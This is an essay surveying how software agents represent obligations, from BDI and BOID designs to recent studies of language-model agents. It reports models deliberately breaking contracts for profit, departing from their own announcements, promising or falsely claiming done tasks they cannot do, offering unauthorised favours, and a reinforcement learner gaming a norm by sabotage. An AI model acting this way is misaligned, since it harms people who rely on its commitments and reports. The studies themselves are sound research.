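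Dignum and colleagues fit obligations into the ordinary cycle of a BDI agent. Such an agent works through a queue of events. It picks an event, lists the plans that respond to it, chooses one, carries out a step, and drops any intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible. Dignum and colleagues add *deontic events*, which join the queue when an obligation comes into force. They write an obligation in roughly this form:

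O<sup>x</sup><sub>a,b</sub>(p | q)

This means that when q is true, a has an obligation to b that p be true, and x is the organisation that enforces the penalty. In the van case, q is that Ben has handed over the van, and p is that the van is back by six. When Ben hands it over, a deontic event is added to the queue of Ann's program, which then looks for a plan to respond to it. The obvious plan is to return the van, but the designer can supply others. Dignum and colleagues mention an unscrupulous agent that responds to a burdensome obligation by leaving the country.

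### Four lists of rules

The cycle still needs a way to settle conflicts. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, proposed one that depends on the order in which an agent draws its conclusions. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the agent has a list of "if … then" rules for each. It decides what to do as follows:

1. It starts with what it has observed.
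2. It finds every rule whose "if" part it has already established and whose "then" part doesn't contradict anything established so far.
3. It applies the rule with the highest priority and adds the conclusion.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, since each conclusion may trigger or block other rules, until no rule adds anything new.
5. It passes the result to a planner, which works out the actions.

Of the 24 ways to rank the four lists, Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires outrank its beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. In an example they take from Richmond Thomason, such an agent concludes that it will take a long vacation although it believes it can't get the time off work. An agent is *social* if it ranks obligations above desires and *selfish* if it does the reverse. An agent that ranks its earlier intentions above both is *simple-minded*,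 or stable.

Suppose that at half past three, Ann's program has observed that she promised to return the van, that Ben has not released her, and that a customer has offered her the removal job. It has two belief rules (B1 and B2), two obligation rules (O1 and O2), one desire (D1) and one intention (I1):

- B1: if she takes the job, the van will not be back by six.
- B2: if the van is back by six, she does not take the job.
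- O1: if she has promised and Ben has not released her, the van is back by six.
- O2: if the van will not be back by six, she offers Ben a share of her fee.
- D1: if someone offers her a better-paid job, she takes it.
- I1: the van is back by six, as she decided in the morning.

B1 and B2 express the same clash, but the program needs both because it applies rules only from "if" to "then". The table shows the results of two orders that differ only in whether obligations or desires come first. Both orders put the morning's intention last, so Ann is open to changing her mind.

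| Rule | Social: beliefs, obligations, desires, intentions | Selfish: beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions |
|---|---|---|
| O1: return the van by six | Applies first | Blocked, because the van will be late |
| B2: do not take the job | Applies after O1 | Not triggered |
| D1: take the job | Blocked by the conclusion of B2 | Applies first |
| B1: the van will be late | Not triggered | Applies after D1 |
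| O2: offer Ben a share | Not triggered | Applies after B1 |
| I1: return the van by six | Adds nothing new | Blocked, because the van will be late |

The selfish program still offers Ben a share of the fee, because none of Ann's desires conflicts with doing so. If she also wanted not to share the fee, the program would apply that desire first, which would block O2 too. Selfishness here is only a rule for settling conflicts, so a selfish agent with few desires might behave very well.

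A simple-minded order, which puts the morning's intention before both obligations and desires, gives a different result. The program applies I1, then B2, and turns the job down, even if it ranks desires above obligations. Intentions can also override obligations. In Broersen and colleagues' example, someone who already intends to go to the cinema goes despite an obligation to visit his mother, unless he reconsiders.

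BOID keeps a rule even when the agent decides not to follow it. In the selfish case, O1 produces no goal but stays on the list. Broersen and colleagues treat a clash between a belief and an obligation as a violation, so the program has the information needed to detect that Ann is in breach.

However, the architecture explains little about what makes O1 an obligation. Obligation rules and desire rules have the same form and differ only in which list they are on and how the agent ranks that list. Unlike the formula that Dignum and colleagues use, BOID also has no slot for the person the agent is obligated to. A release affects O1 only because O1's condition happens to mention one. Broersen and colleagues ran their examples in a prototype, but they did not compare it with a program that stored obligations as high-priority desires. In a case as simple as the van, such a program would reach the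 same conclusions.

### Comparing whole outcomes

A fixed ranking is crude, as it was in TRAINS-93. The social program would turn down any job, however well paid, to meet a deadline that Ben might not care about, and the selfish one would break a serious promise for a trivial gain. The full version of BOID therefore allows rules to tie. When they do, the program works out several complete outcomes, and another component chooses one.

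Broersen and colleagues use an example from Dignum and colleagues to explain why the outcomes need to be complete. Al owes Bob one task and Chris another, and can't do both. There is also a norm that Al should tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's task. Bob's task may be trivial, so if Al compares only the two tasks, he may drop it without much thought. But he would then have to tell Bob, and people would think him unreliable if he didn't. The duty to tell Bob doesn't exist until Al decides against Bob's task, so he can take it into account only by working out what each choice would lead to.

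Broersen and colleagues list several ways to choose among outcomes, such as picking one at random or picking the one that satisfies the most desires. They say all of these have drawbacks, and they leave the matter to further research. *BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) extends the architecture to make explicit how an agent adopts and ranks future goals.

The choice is difficult even with few options. In Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg's *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, a program tries to buy its owner a book. It orders a copy from Amazon for $40 and is then notified that it has won an eBay auction at $35. Next, it is notified that a broker has found a copy for $28, which it had committed to buy. The owner needs only one copy and can spend at most $50. Cancelling the Amazon order may cost $10, not paying on eBay would damage the owner's public reputation, and backing out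 of the broker's deal would cause some hassle.

Each kind of motive favours a different seller. The penalties favour paying Amazon. A norm that public commitments come first favours eBay. The owner's wish to save money favours the broker, since $28 plus the cancellation fee is still less than $40. The best choice may also depend on whether the owner will use eBay again, since a bad reputation there matters less if they never will.

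Whichever seller the program pays, it needs its list of obligations afterwards to determine what it still owes the other two, as with the overdue van.

### Obligations that begin with a violation

O2, the rule about sharing the fee, applies only if Ann is going to break her promise. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. A program designed for agents who always obey doesn't need such rules, but most promises, contracts and laws rely on them.

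Obligations that apply only when another has been broken are awkward to formalise. Ann ought to return the van on time, but she also ought to offer Ben a share of the fee, which makes sense only if she returns it late. The logic that Dignum and colleagues use avoids a contradiction by ranking possible situations. Suppose the best situation is one in which the van is back on time, the next best is one in which it is late and Ben gets a share of the fee, and the worst is one in which it is late and he gets nothing. Ann ought to return the van on time because that is what happens in the best situation overall. If the van is late, she ought to offer Ben a share because he gets one in the best of the situations where it is late.

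Dignum and colleagues base this ranking on how severe the punishment would be. This has the same problem as defining obligation by sanctions, because if nobody would punish Ann, no late situation is worse than any other. But the method doesn't depend on punishment, and a designer could instead rank the situations by how badly Ann treats Ben in each one.

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo build agents with defeasible logic, in which a conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it. They write an obligation and its remedies as a chain, joined by the symbol ⊗:

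return the van by six ⊗ offer Ben a share of the fee

Ann owes the first item. If she fails to do it, she owes the second to make up for the failure. This lets a program distinguish someone who broke a promise and made amends from someone who only broke it.

Other designers have focused on making norms interfere less with the rest of an agent's reasoning. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that helps emergency teams during a flood. One of its plans is to isolate a flooded area, evacuate the people there to another area, and send in emergency services. A norm forbids the agent from evacuating anyone into an unsafe area.

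Meneguzzi and colleagues' agent rules out only the ways of carrying out a plan that would violate a norm, whereas some earlier designs would have removed the whole plan. In their model, isolating an area makes the next one unsafe, so if area 2 floods, the agent can't send people to area 3 without breaking the norm. It can still send them to area 4 if that is safe. If the agent can't achieve its goal without violating a norm, it can consider violations step by step and may choose one that has higher utility.

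Meneguzzi and colleagues report that these checks add very little computation compared with the rest of the agent's reasoning. This weakens the practical objection that explicit norms would make agents slow. But the model assumes that actions always succeed, so the agent judges its plans by their intended effects. Ann's program would count a plan to be back by six as compliance, without considering possible traffic delays.

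### Learning to get round a norm

All these designs require someone to write the rules. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and designers can discourage violations by penalising them. But it is then hard to tell what the program has learned, including whether it would deliberately break a norm.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines the two methods in a design called π-NoCCHIO. The learner pursues rewards, while advisors representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the present situation. For instance, one might argue that a ban on speeding applies to a taxi, and another that it doesn't because a passenger is seriously ill. A separate component decides which arguments stand, and the learner receives this judgement during training. Alcaraz trained such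 agents to drive simulated taxis and tracked both their rewards and their norm violations.

The norms and their exceptions are explicit, but the learner doesn't have to reason about them. It only has to learn to act in ways the advisors approve of. Alcaraz acknowledges that someone often has to write the norms by hand, and that listing the exceptions, and the exceptions to those, may be even harder. The thesis therefore adds an algorithm that extracts such reasons automatically.

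An agent can also learn to get around norms without violating them, a problem Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. Suppose Ann's promise lapses if the van breaks down, and her program loses reward for each violation. The program might learn to let the engine run out of oil whenever a better job comes along. Ben would then have good reason to complain, even though the program's record would show no violations.

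To test countermeasures, Alcaraz varied whether the agent or something else made the norm lapse, and whether the agent could reach its goal while fully complying. The first distinction matters for promises too. Ann has an excuse if the van breaks down on its own, but not if she broke it to get out of her promise. A program that records only whether an obligation is in force can't distinguish these cases, so it also needs to record how the obligation lapsed.

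### Does it matter where a goal comes from?

A reductionist can reply that an obligation affects what any of these agents does only by first producing a goal or an intention, which the agent then treats like any other. The designers largely agree. BOID's planner receives a single set of conclusions, and Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg describe a process that generates goals from desires, obligations and norms. *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing* (Castelfranchi, 2013) holds that norms work by inducing goals in agents who regulate themselves. An obligation might then be one source of goals among others, such as hunger.

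Modgil and Luck apply this approach in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*. In one example, an agent going to a conference in Hawaii wants to stay on Waikiki beach, but a norm requires a cheap hotel. Another agent can threaten to withhold funding for a later trip to Leipzig. The two can then argue about whether losing that funding matters more than staying on the beach, and whether the weather will be warm enough for the beach to be worth visiting. Modgil and Luck treat the norm as a goal of the system and explicitly adopt the view that norms don't motivate by themselves, so the agent complies only if the rewards and punishments persuade it.

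Castelfranchi rejects this last step. He argues that people should ideally adopt a norm for its own sake, not to avoid sanctions, and that adopting a norm, unlike following a habit, requires recognising it as a norm. If he is right, obligations do work through goals, but we can't explain why someone has the goal without mentioning what she thinks she has to do. His claim is about people, so a designer can still build agents of Modgil and Luck's kind, although they will misbehave where enforcement is weak.

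Even if every obligation becomes a goal, the reason for the goal affects what the agent should do later. Suppose two programs have the goal of getting a van to Ben's by six. Ann's has it because she promised Ben, and Carl's has it because he wants to pick up a bicycle that Ben is selling. If Ben writes "keep the van till Monday", Ann's program can drop the goal, but Carl's still has a reason to pursue it. Carl's program can drop the goal if he loses interest in the bicycle, whereas a loss of interest on Ann's part would not release her from her promise.

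They should also respond differently to a breakdown. Carl's program looks for another way to collect the bicycle. Ann's should look for another way to get the van back. If the van isn't back by six o'clock, her program should also make amends to Ben, which is not another way to achieve the original goal.

The reductionist can again attach a condition to the goal. If the goal is labelled "because she promised Ben, and he has not released her", Ann's program can work out when to drop it and whom to compensate. This works as long as there is a goal to label. But in the selfish run of BOID, the desire for the job blocked O1, so the program never formed the goal of returning the van that afternoon. To determine at seven that Ann owes Ben something, the program has to check the promise itself. The designer could call the file "promises outstanding" to avoid the word "obligation", but it would still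 be a separate record of what Ann owes.

The record also makes the program's explanations more useful. If Ben asks why the van is late, a program that stores only goals can report that Ann had a better-paid job. A program that also stores the blocked rule can add that it had a record of the promise but ranked the job above it. Ben can then ask for a different ranking before he lends Ann the van again.

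## Do language-model agents need their obligations written down?

BOID's designers could point to the rule in their program about returning the van. A language-model agent consists of a large language model, which is a network trained to predict text, and software that lets the model send messages, use tools and act on the results. Nobody builds its beliefs, goals and obligations as separate parts. If Ann left her bookings to such an agent and it got the van back to Ben by six, an engineer who inspected it would find billions of numbers and some instructions in English, rather than a rule like BOID's.

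A norm or obligation can still influence the agent from several places, and it matters which one.

| Where it is | In the van case | How long it lasts | Can Ben's company inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, the text the model reads before acting | "Return borrowed vehicles on time" | As long as Ann's company leaves it there | Only if Ann's company shares the prompt |
| In the model itself, after training | A tendency to keep promises | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Not directly, but testers can look for it in what the agent does |
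| In a store outside the model | A ledger entry, "van due at Ben's by six" | Until someone authorised changes it | Yes, if the companies share the ledger |

An entry in a ledger does nothing by itself. Other software has to copy it into the prompt or act on it directly.

### Norms defined by behaviour alone

Definitions like Bicchieri's, which depend on what people expect of each other, are hard to apply when nobody can say what an agent believes. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, therefore leave beliefs out. They build on a definition that Westra and colleagues proposed for animals, and count something as a norm if:

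1. it is a regularity in how a group behaves;
2. members keep it up by how they react to one another's conformity and deviance;
3. a similar group could have settled on a different regularity.

The second condition requires that each agent has something at stake that other agents can improve or worsen. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened, so nobody has to decide whether a program really cares.

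Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same water hole because of the landscape, not because they react to each other. The third condition excludes races. Trading firms competing to react first to price changes cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 with a dedicated cable, and then to 8.5 with microwave links. Each firm's speed hurts the others, yet every market of this design ends up in the same race. In Indian sharecropping, by contrast, almost everyone in a village divides the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but villages with similar soil and rainfall use different terms.

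Anagnou and Salge turn the conditions into three tests that researchers can run on any group of agents:

- **Regularity:** see whether the members' behaviour becomes more alike.
- **Social maintenance:** take away the members' means of rewarding and punishing each other, and see whether the regularity disappears. If it survives, it still counts as long as the same group maintained it earlier.
- **Multiple equilibria:** run the group many times under similar conditions, and see whether it settles on different behaviour.

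Anagnou and Salge apply their tests to an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025), in which populations of 24 language-model agents played a naming game. Each round paired two agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its own last five interactions and was told to maximise its points, but did not know that it belonged to a population. The populations reliably converged on a single name, so they pass the regularity test. The name varied between runs, although populations favoured some names even where individual agents had no such preference. Anagnou and Salge infer social maintenance from the payoffs, since each agent can make its partner lose points. Their own test for it would require removing the payoffs and checking whether the agents kept using the name.

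Flint and colleagues (2026) found that the word a population settles on can depend on the population's size. They tested four models on eleven pairs of competing words, with the same payoffs and memory. For large populations, they replaced the models with simple simulated agents that chose words with the probabilities measured in each model. Small preferences reinforced each other as a population grew, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Anagnou and Salge no longer call the shared word a norm above this threshold, because rerunning the game never produces a different one.

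In the naming game, nobody wrote a rule about which name to use, and no agent needed to represent one. The experimenters supplied the stake by telling agents in the prompt to earn points, and that instruction and a few remembered results were enough. This supports the explanatory claim for conventions, where everyone gains by doing what the others do. The game doesn't test cases like Ann's, because none of its players gains by breaking a promise.

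The behavioural definition does not separate obligations from other social pressures. The protection racket passes all three tests if shopkeepers pay regularly, stop when the gang can no longer punish them, and pay different amounts in similar towns. Promise-keeping might fail them. If every population that traded came to keep its promises, because those that broke them collapsed, there would be only one equilibrium, but people would still owe each other what they had promised. The definition is useful for finding out what a group of agents does without assuming that they think like people, but it was not designed for determining what one agent owes another.

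Anagnou and Salge also discuss a norm-like tendency that comes from training. Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that they could answer correctly, but preceded each with a transcript in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer. Anagnou and Salge do not count this as a norm, because the other participants were only lines of text and could not react. They call it an *emulated regularity*, meaning that the model reproduces a human habit without the social reactions that sustained it among humans. Bito and colleagues (2026) found that five of six models conformed more when, for example, the ballot was named or the vote would count in a performance review. Training can therefore lead an agent to behave as if others could hold it to account when nobody can.

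### Can models tell which norm applies?

Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks a robot for "a mug", and one mug is clean while two have old coffee in them. The robot should bring the clean one if the person is serving drinks, and a dirty one if the person is washing up. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested models on 9,000 such requests. To create them, they showed 120 written scenes to 210 people, kept the 51 in which the object picked out by the scene's norm got the most votes or tied for the most, and generated variations on those.

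GPT-4.1, the best of the twelve models, chose the expected object 57% of the time from a description of the scene, and 60% when the description also came in a formal notation. When Abrams and colleagues added a list of the norms to the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 99.6%. Across all the models, the list raised average accuracy from about 44% to 71%. One small model, Llama-3 3B, reached only 27% with the list.

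The gain from the list may overstate how much knowledge of the norms the models lacked. Depending on the norm, only 31–65% of people's answers named the expected object and nothing else, so some of the models' "wrong" answers were probably reasonable. The list also contained the rules on which the test items were based. A rule such as "clean items that are dirty" indicates which interpretation the testers intended, whether or not the model already had the information that people wash dirty mugs.

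Models did much better when the norm was plain from the story itself. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and giving up a seat to an elderly person. In some, bystanders praised or scolded the main character. In others, somebody also punished the bystanders who had failed to object. The models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had violated it. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL got more than 96% right. All five models did worse on comic strips of the same stories, and worse on the more complex norms. GPT-4o scored highest in both formats, but it had also generated the stories and the strips, which may have helped it.

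Newer models have since replaced the ones in these two evaluations, so the scores are better evidence about what makes the task hard than about what today's agents can do. Recognising a norm also doesn't guarantee following it, so an agent that answers every question about queue-jumping correctly might still jump a queue.

### Contracts that stop paying

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests Ann's situation more closely. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a catering supplier carry out a contract over eleven weeks, with payment weeks alternating with production weeks. The customer decides how much to pay. The supplier buys ingredients, loses some to spoilage and failed deliveries, and decides how many dishes to deliver. Ingredient prices can change, so a contract that looked profitable at the start can become a burden.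 Once the contract is in force, the two sides cannot renegotiate or send messages, and there is no court to enforce it.

Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles on 180 ready-made contracts. They instructed the models to maximise utility, which for the supplier meant profit. In the most relevant games, the models played against a conventional program that kept the contract for as long as they did. The models still broke the contract first in 16–90% of these games, depending on the model and the role.

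| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| Conventional program that tries to comply | 2.8% | 49.0 |

The highest rate, 90%, was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, as Hobbes's Foole recommends. One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped because it had calculated that continuing would lose money.

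The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to satisfy as when they were hard, so difficulty does not explain the overall pattern. Some violations were accidents, but in a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, 94% of the customers' violations were deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'.

Sajja and colleagues then changed the prompt. In some games they told the models not to break the contract first, and in others that the parties would deal with each other again. These additions cut violations to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. They also reduced the models' earnings, especially when the models played suppliers and earned substantially less than the conventional program.

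The models had access to the contract in every version, so writing the obligation down was not enough to make them honour it. They also needed a reason to rank it above profit, just as BOID needs an order of priority as well as a list of obligations. A warning about future dealings gives them that reason through their own goals, while a prohibition relies on their obedience to whoever writes the prompt. If Ann's company adds "never break an agreement first", her agent will probably return the van, but the company can delete the sentence at half past three. Ann's company can then release the agent from its obligation, a power that should belong to Ben.

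These results don't show how the models would behave without an instruction to maximise utility. A person given the same instruction might treat the task as a game, like a poker player who bluffs without guilt. The models also hadn't negotiated these contracts themselves. The contracts were more like promises an employee inherits from a predecessor, which are still binding but may feel less so.

### Announcements and promises

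Other experiments have models state what they will do and then let them act differently. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters chose the announcements. They told each of nine models what it and the other players had publicly announced in a one-off game, and the payoffs for every outcome. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. When they could profit by departing, they did so 73% of the time on average if it would not harm the group and 38% of the time if it would. In most cases, their written reasoning did not mention that they were breaking their word.

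The models had not chosen these announcements, and their incentives never changed. In a later study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. Each agent first wrote a private plan, then announced a move, and then chose what to do. The same model could be reliable in one game and almost never keep to its announcements in another:

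| Model | Lowest rate of departing from its announcement | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Where the rates were highest, the private plan had already described the departure more than 90% of the time.

An agent can depart from what it announced without breaking a promise. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish at the others' expense. Groups of Llama agents kept announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They departed from their announcements 98.4% of the time, and everyone was better off, so no diner would have grounds for complaint.

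*When Agents Lie* also tested different models together. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned 0.02 on average, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The Llama agent ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would, as if their announcements were commitments. The Claude agents behaved as if announcements were not binding. FIPA's designers and Singh had likewise disagreed about whether saying "I will" reports an intention or creates an obligation. Agents from different companies need a shared answer to that question, and they cannot rely on training to give them one.

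Explicit promises are easier to judge. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game in which agents contribute tokens to a common fund. An agent running on the model Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute 15 tokens, and broke 13.3% of them. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting an agreement as abandoned only if the agent said something specific enough for its partner to rely on and then acted against it "without public warning, retraction, or renegotiation". This standard takes account of what the partner was entitled to expect, but an agent that gives notice has not abandoned the agreement. Ann would therefore have met the standard if she had rung Ben at half past three to say that she was keeping the van. As with a joint persistent goal, she would have to tell him but would not need his agreement.

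### Promises that nothing will carry out

A language model does nothing between messages, so a chatbot with no other software that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" has no intention that could last until then. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use Singh's account of commitments to study such promises. They sent models 293 requests, such as to remember an allergy or report when a job had finished, and varied which tools the models had.

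Four small open-weight models, given no tools and no information about how they ran, either promised something they had no means to do or falsely reported that it was already done in 45.9% of their replies. Most of these failures were promises. GPT-6.1 Sol usually explained that it couldn't help, so it failed in only 4.4% of its replies, but it was also the study's judge.

Tang and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the failures. The table shows the change for the small models, in percentage points.

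| Change | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduling tool | Wrongly refused requests with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in the prompt what the agent can do between messages | −20.9 | No clear change | +1.9 |
| Add rules to the prompt about when to promise and when to use a tool | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

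Facts in the prompt helped only when there was nothing the agent could do. None of these changes reliably got a model to set the reminder it had promised, and the rewriting step worked by removing the promise. With a scheduler available, the small models still failed to use it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

A promise made by an agent like this can last only if it is recorded outside the model. BDI agents keep their intentions from one moment to the next, so a reductionist can say that Ann's program remains committed because it still intends to return the van. A chatbot has no such lasting intention. However, the record doesn't have to represent an obligation. A timer that sends "pay the rent" at nine o'clock is enough, without any entry for who owes what to whom. That entry becomes useful when the user cancels the reminder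 or the message fails to arrive.

It would also help to record who the debtor is. In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), agents acted for two employees, Alice and Carol, who each had an interest in who took on a piece of work. Of 180 agents, 31 offered the other side a favour, such as a review or "I owe you one", without authorisation from the employee who would have had to honour it. Claude Opus 5 made such offers in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A ledger that accepted a commitment only from the debtor, or from someone with authority to act for her, would reject these offers.

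Gürcan and Challenger (2026) propose such an architecture in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*. The model interprets situations and decides what to do, while separate stores hold commitments, norms and relationships. Before each decision, the software copies the relevant entries into a description of the agent's role. This would keep a promise available to the agent through a long conversation or a change of model. Gürcan and Challenger have not tested the design, and ContractSim suggests that it would not be enough to make agents keep their commitments, since its agents broke contracts that were in front of them.

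### Eight coders and a manager

Teams raise a different problem, because every member may know what has to be done while none treats it as their own job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

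The agents could not meet both the sepsis-detection goal and the cost goal, so they had to choose which to give up. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them would mean treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home would cost $500 each, so the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave a task either to a single agent or to a team, in which a manager divided it among eight coders, who could not message each other. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and no more than about 5 with the two weaker models.

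The researchers then tried several changes to the team:

- a group chat;
- reviews of each coder's work, by the manager, by other coders or by dedicated reviewers, with or without instructions to look for safety problems;
- an instruction making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system;
- an instruction to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do;
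- a *safety lead*, one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file;
- a *safety document*, in which the manager set out safety requirements for everyone before dividing up the work.

Only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents. The lead alone did so on three of the five models, while the document alone helped only a little and inconsistently. Group chat helped somewhat on the two newest models, but the reviews and the other two instructions did not bring teams back to that level.

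To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team these actions explained.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
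|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The lead seems to work by ensuring that somebody checks the whole program and deals with any problems they find. In ordinary teams, agents more often left a problem alone because it lay outside their own part. The document seems instead to make each coder more cautious. This analysis is only suggestive, because the model reading the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have biased its judgement, and the three actions were not randomised.

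In a second task, teams built a program that recommends news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. The lead and document were again the most reliable combination, although teams running on Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below single agents. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a model's performance in one kind of team does not reliably predict its performance in another. Teams in a third set of tasks wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, appointing an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a document raised it further.

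These experiments count against the idea that a shared goal is enough for a team. The teams had the same goals and ran on the same models as the single agents, and their members had no conflicting private interests. The experiments also show that an obligation has to be assigned to a particular agent. Telling all eight coders that each was responsible for the whole system helped much less than telling only one. Similarly, if Ben asks a crowd where the station is, each person can leave it to someone else to answer.

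But the single agents did well without being given a special responsibility, so an explicit obligation is not always necessary. A reductionist can also say that the lead simply received the goal of making the whole system safe and the power to pursue it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not compare a coder who was "responsible" for safety with one who merely had safety as a goal, and the two might behave alike. The results do support keeping a separate record of whose job safety is, whatever the designer calls it.

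### Training agents on the norms of a role

A safety lead's duties come with the job, like those of the travel agent who has to find flights to Paris. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose that developers align AI systems in general with the social, legal and moral norms of their roles instead of with human preferences. An agent that serves Ann's preferences takes the removal job at half past three because she now wants it. An agent that follows the norms for a booking manager returns the van, or at least tells her that she can't accept the job without Ben's agreement. In ContractSim, which Zhi-Xuan also worked on, agents instructed to serve one party's interests routinely broke that party's contracts.

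One objection is that a group's norms can be bad. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which agents could punish cheats and anyone who let cheats go unpunished. When the experimenters prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished anyone who tried to stop it. An agent aligned with that group's norms would therefore punish the honest members.

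A defender can answer that developers should use only norms that the people affected would accept. This excludes the cheats' norm and the protection racket, but developers must then judge what people would accept, and the obvious evidence is what those people want. Developers would therefore use preferences to choose the norms, though the agent would not use them to make each decision. This still matters for Ben, because Ann's wish for more money could no longer override her promise to him.

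An agent that learned norms in training would still need a record of particular promises. Training can teach it that borrowers should return things on time, but if Ann borrowed Ben's van this morning and promised to have it back by six, the agent can only learn that from its prompt or another record.
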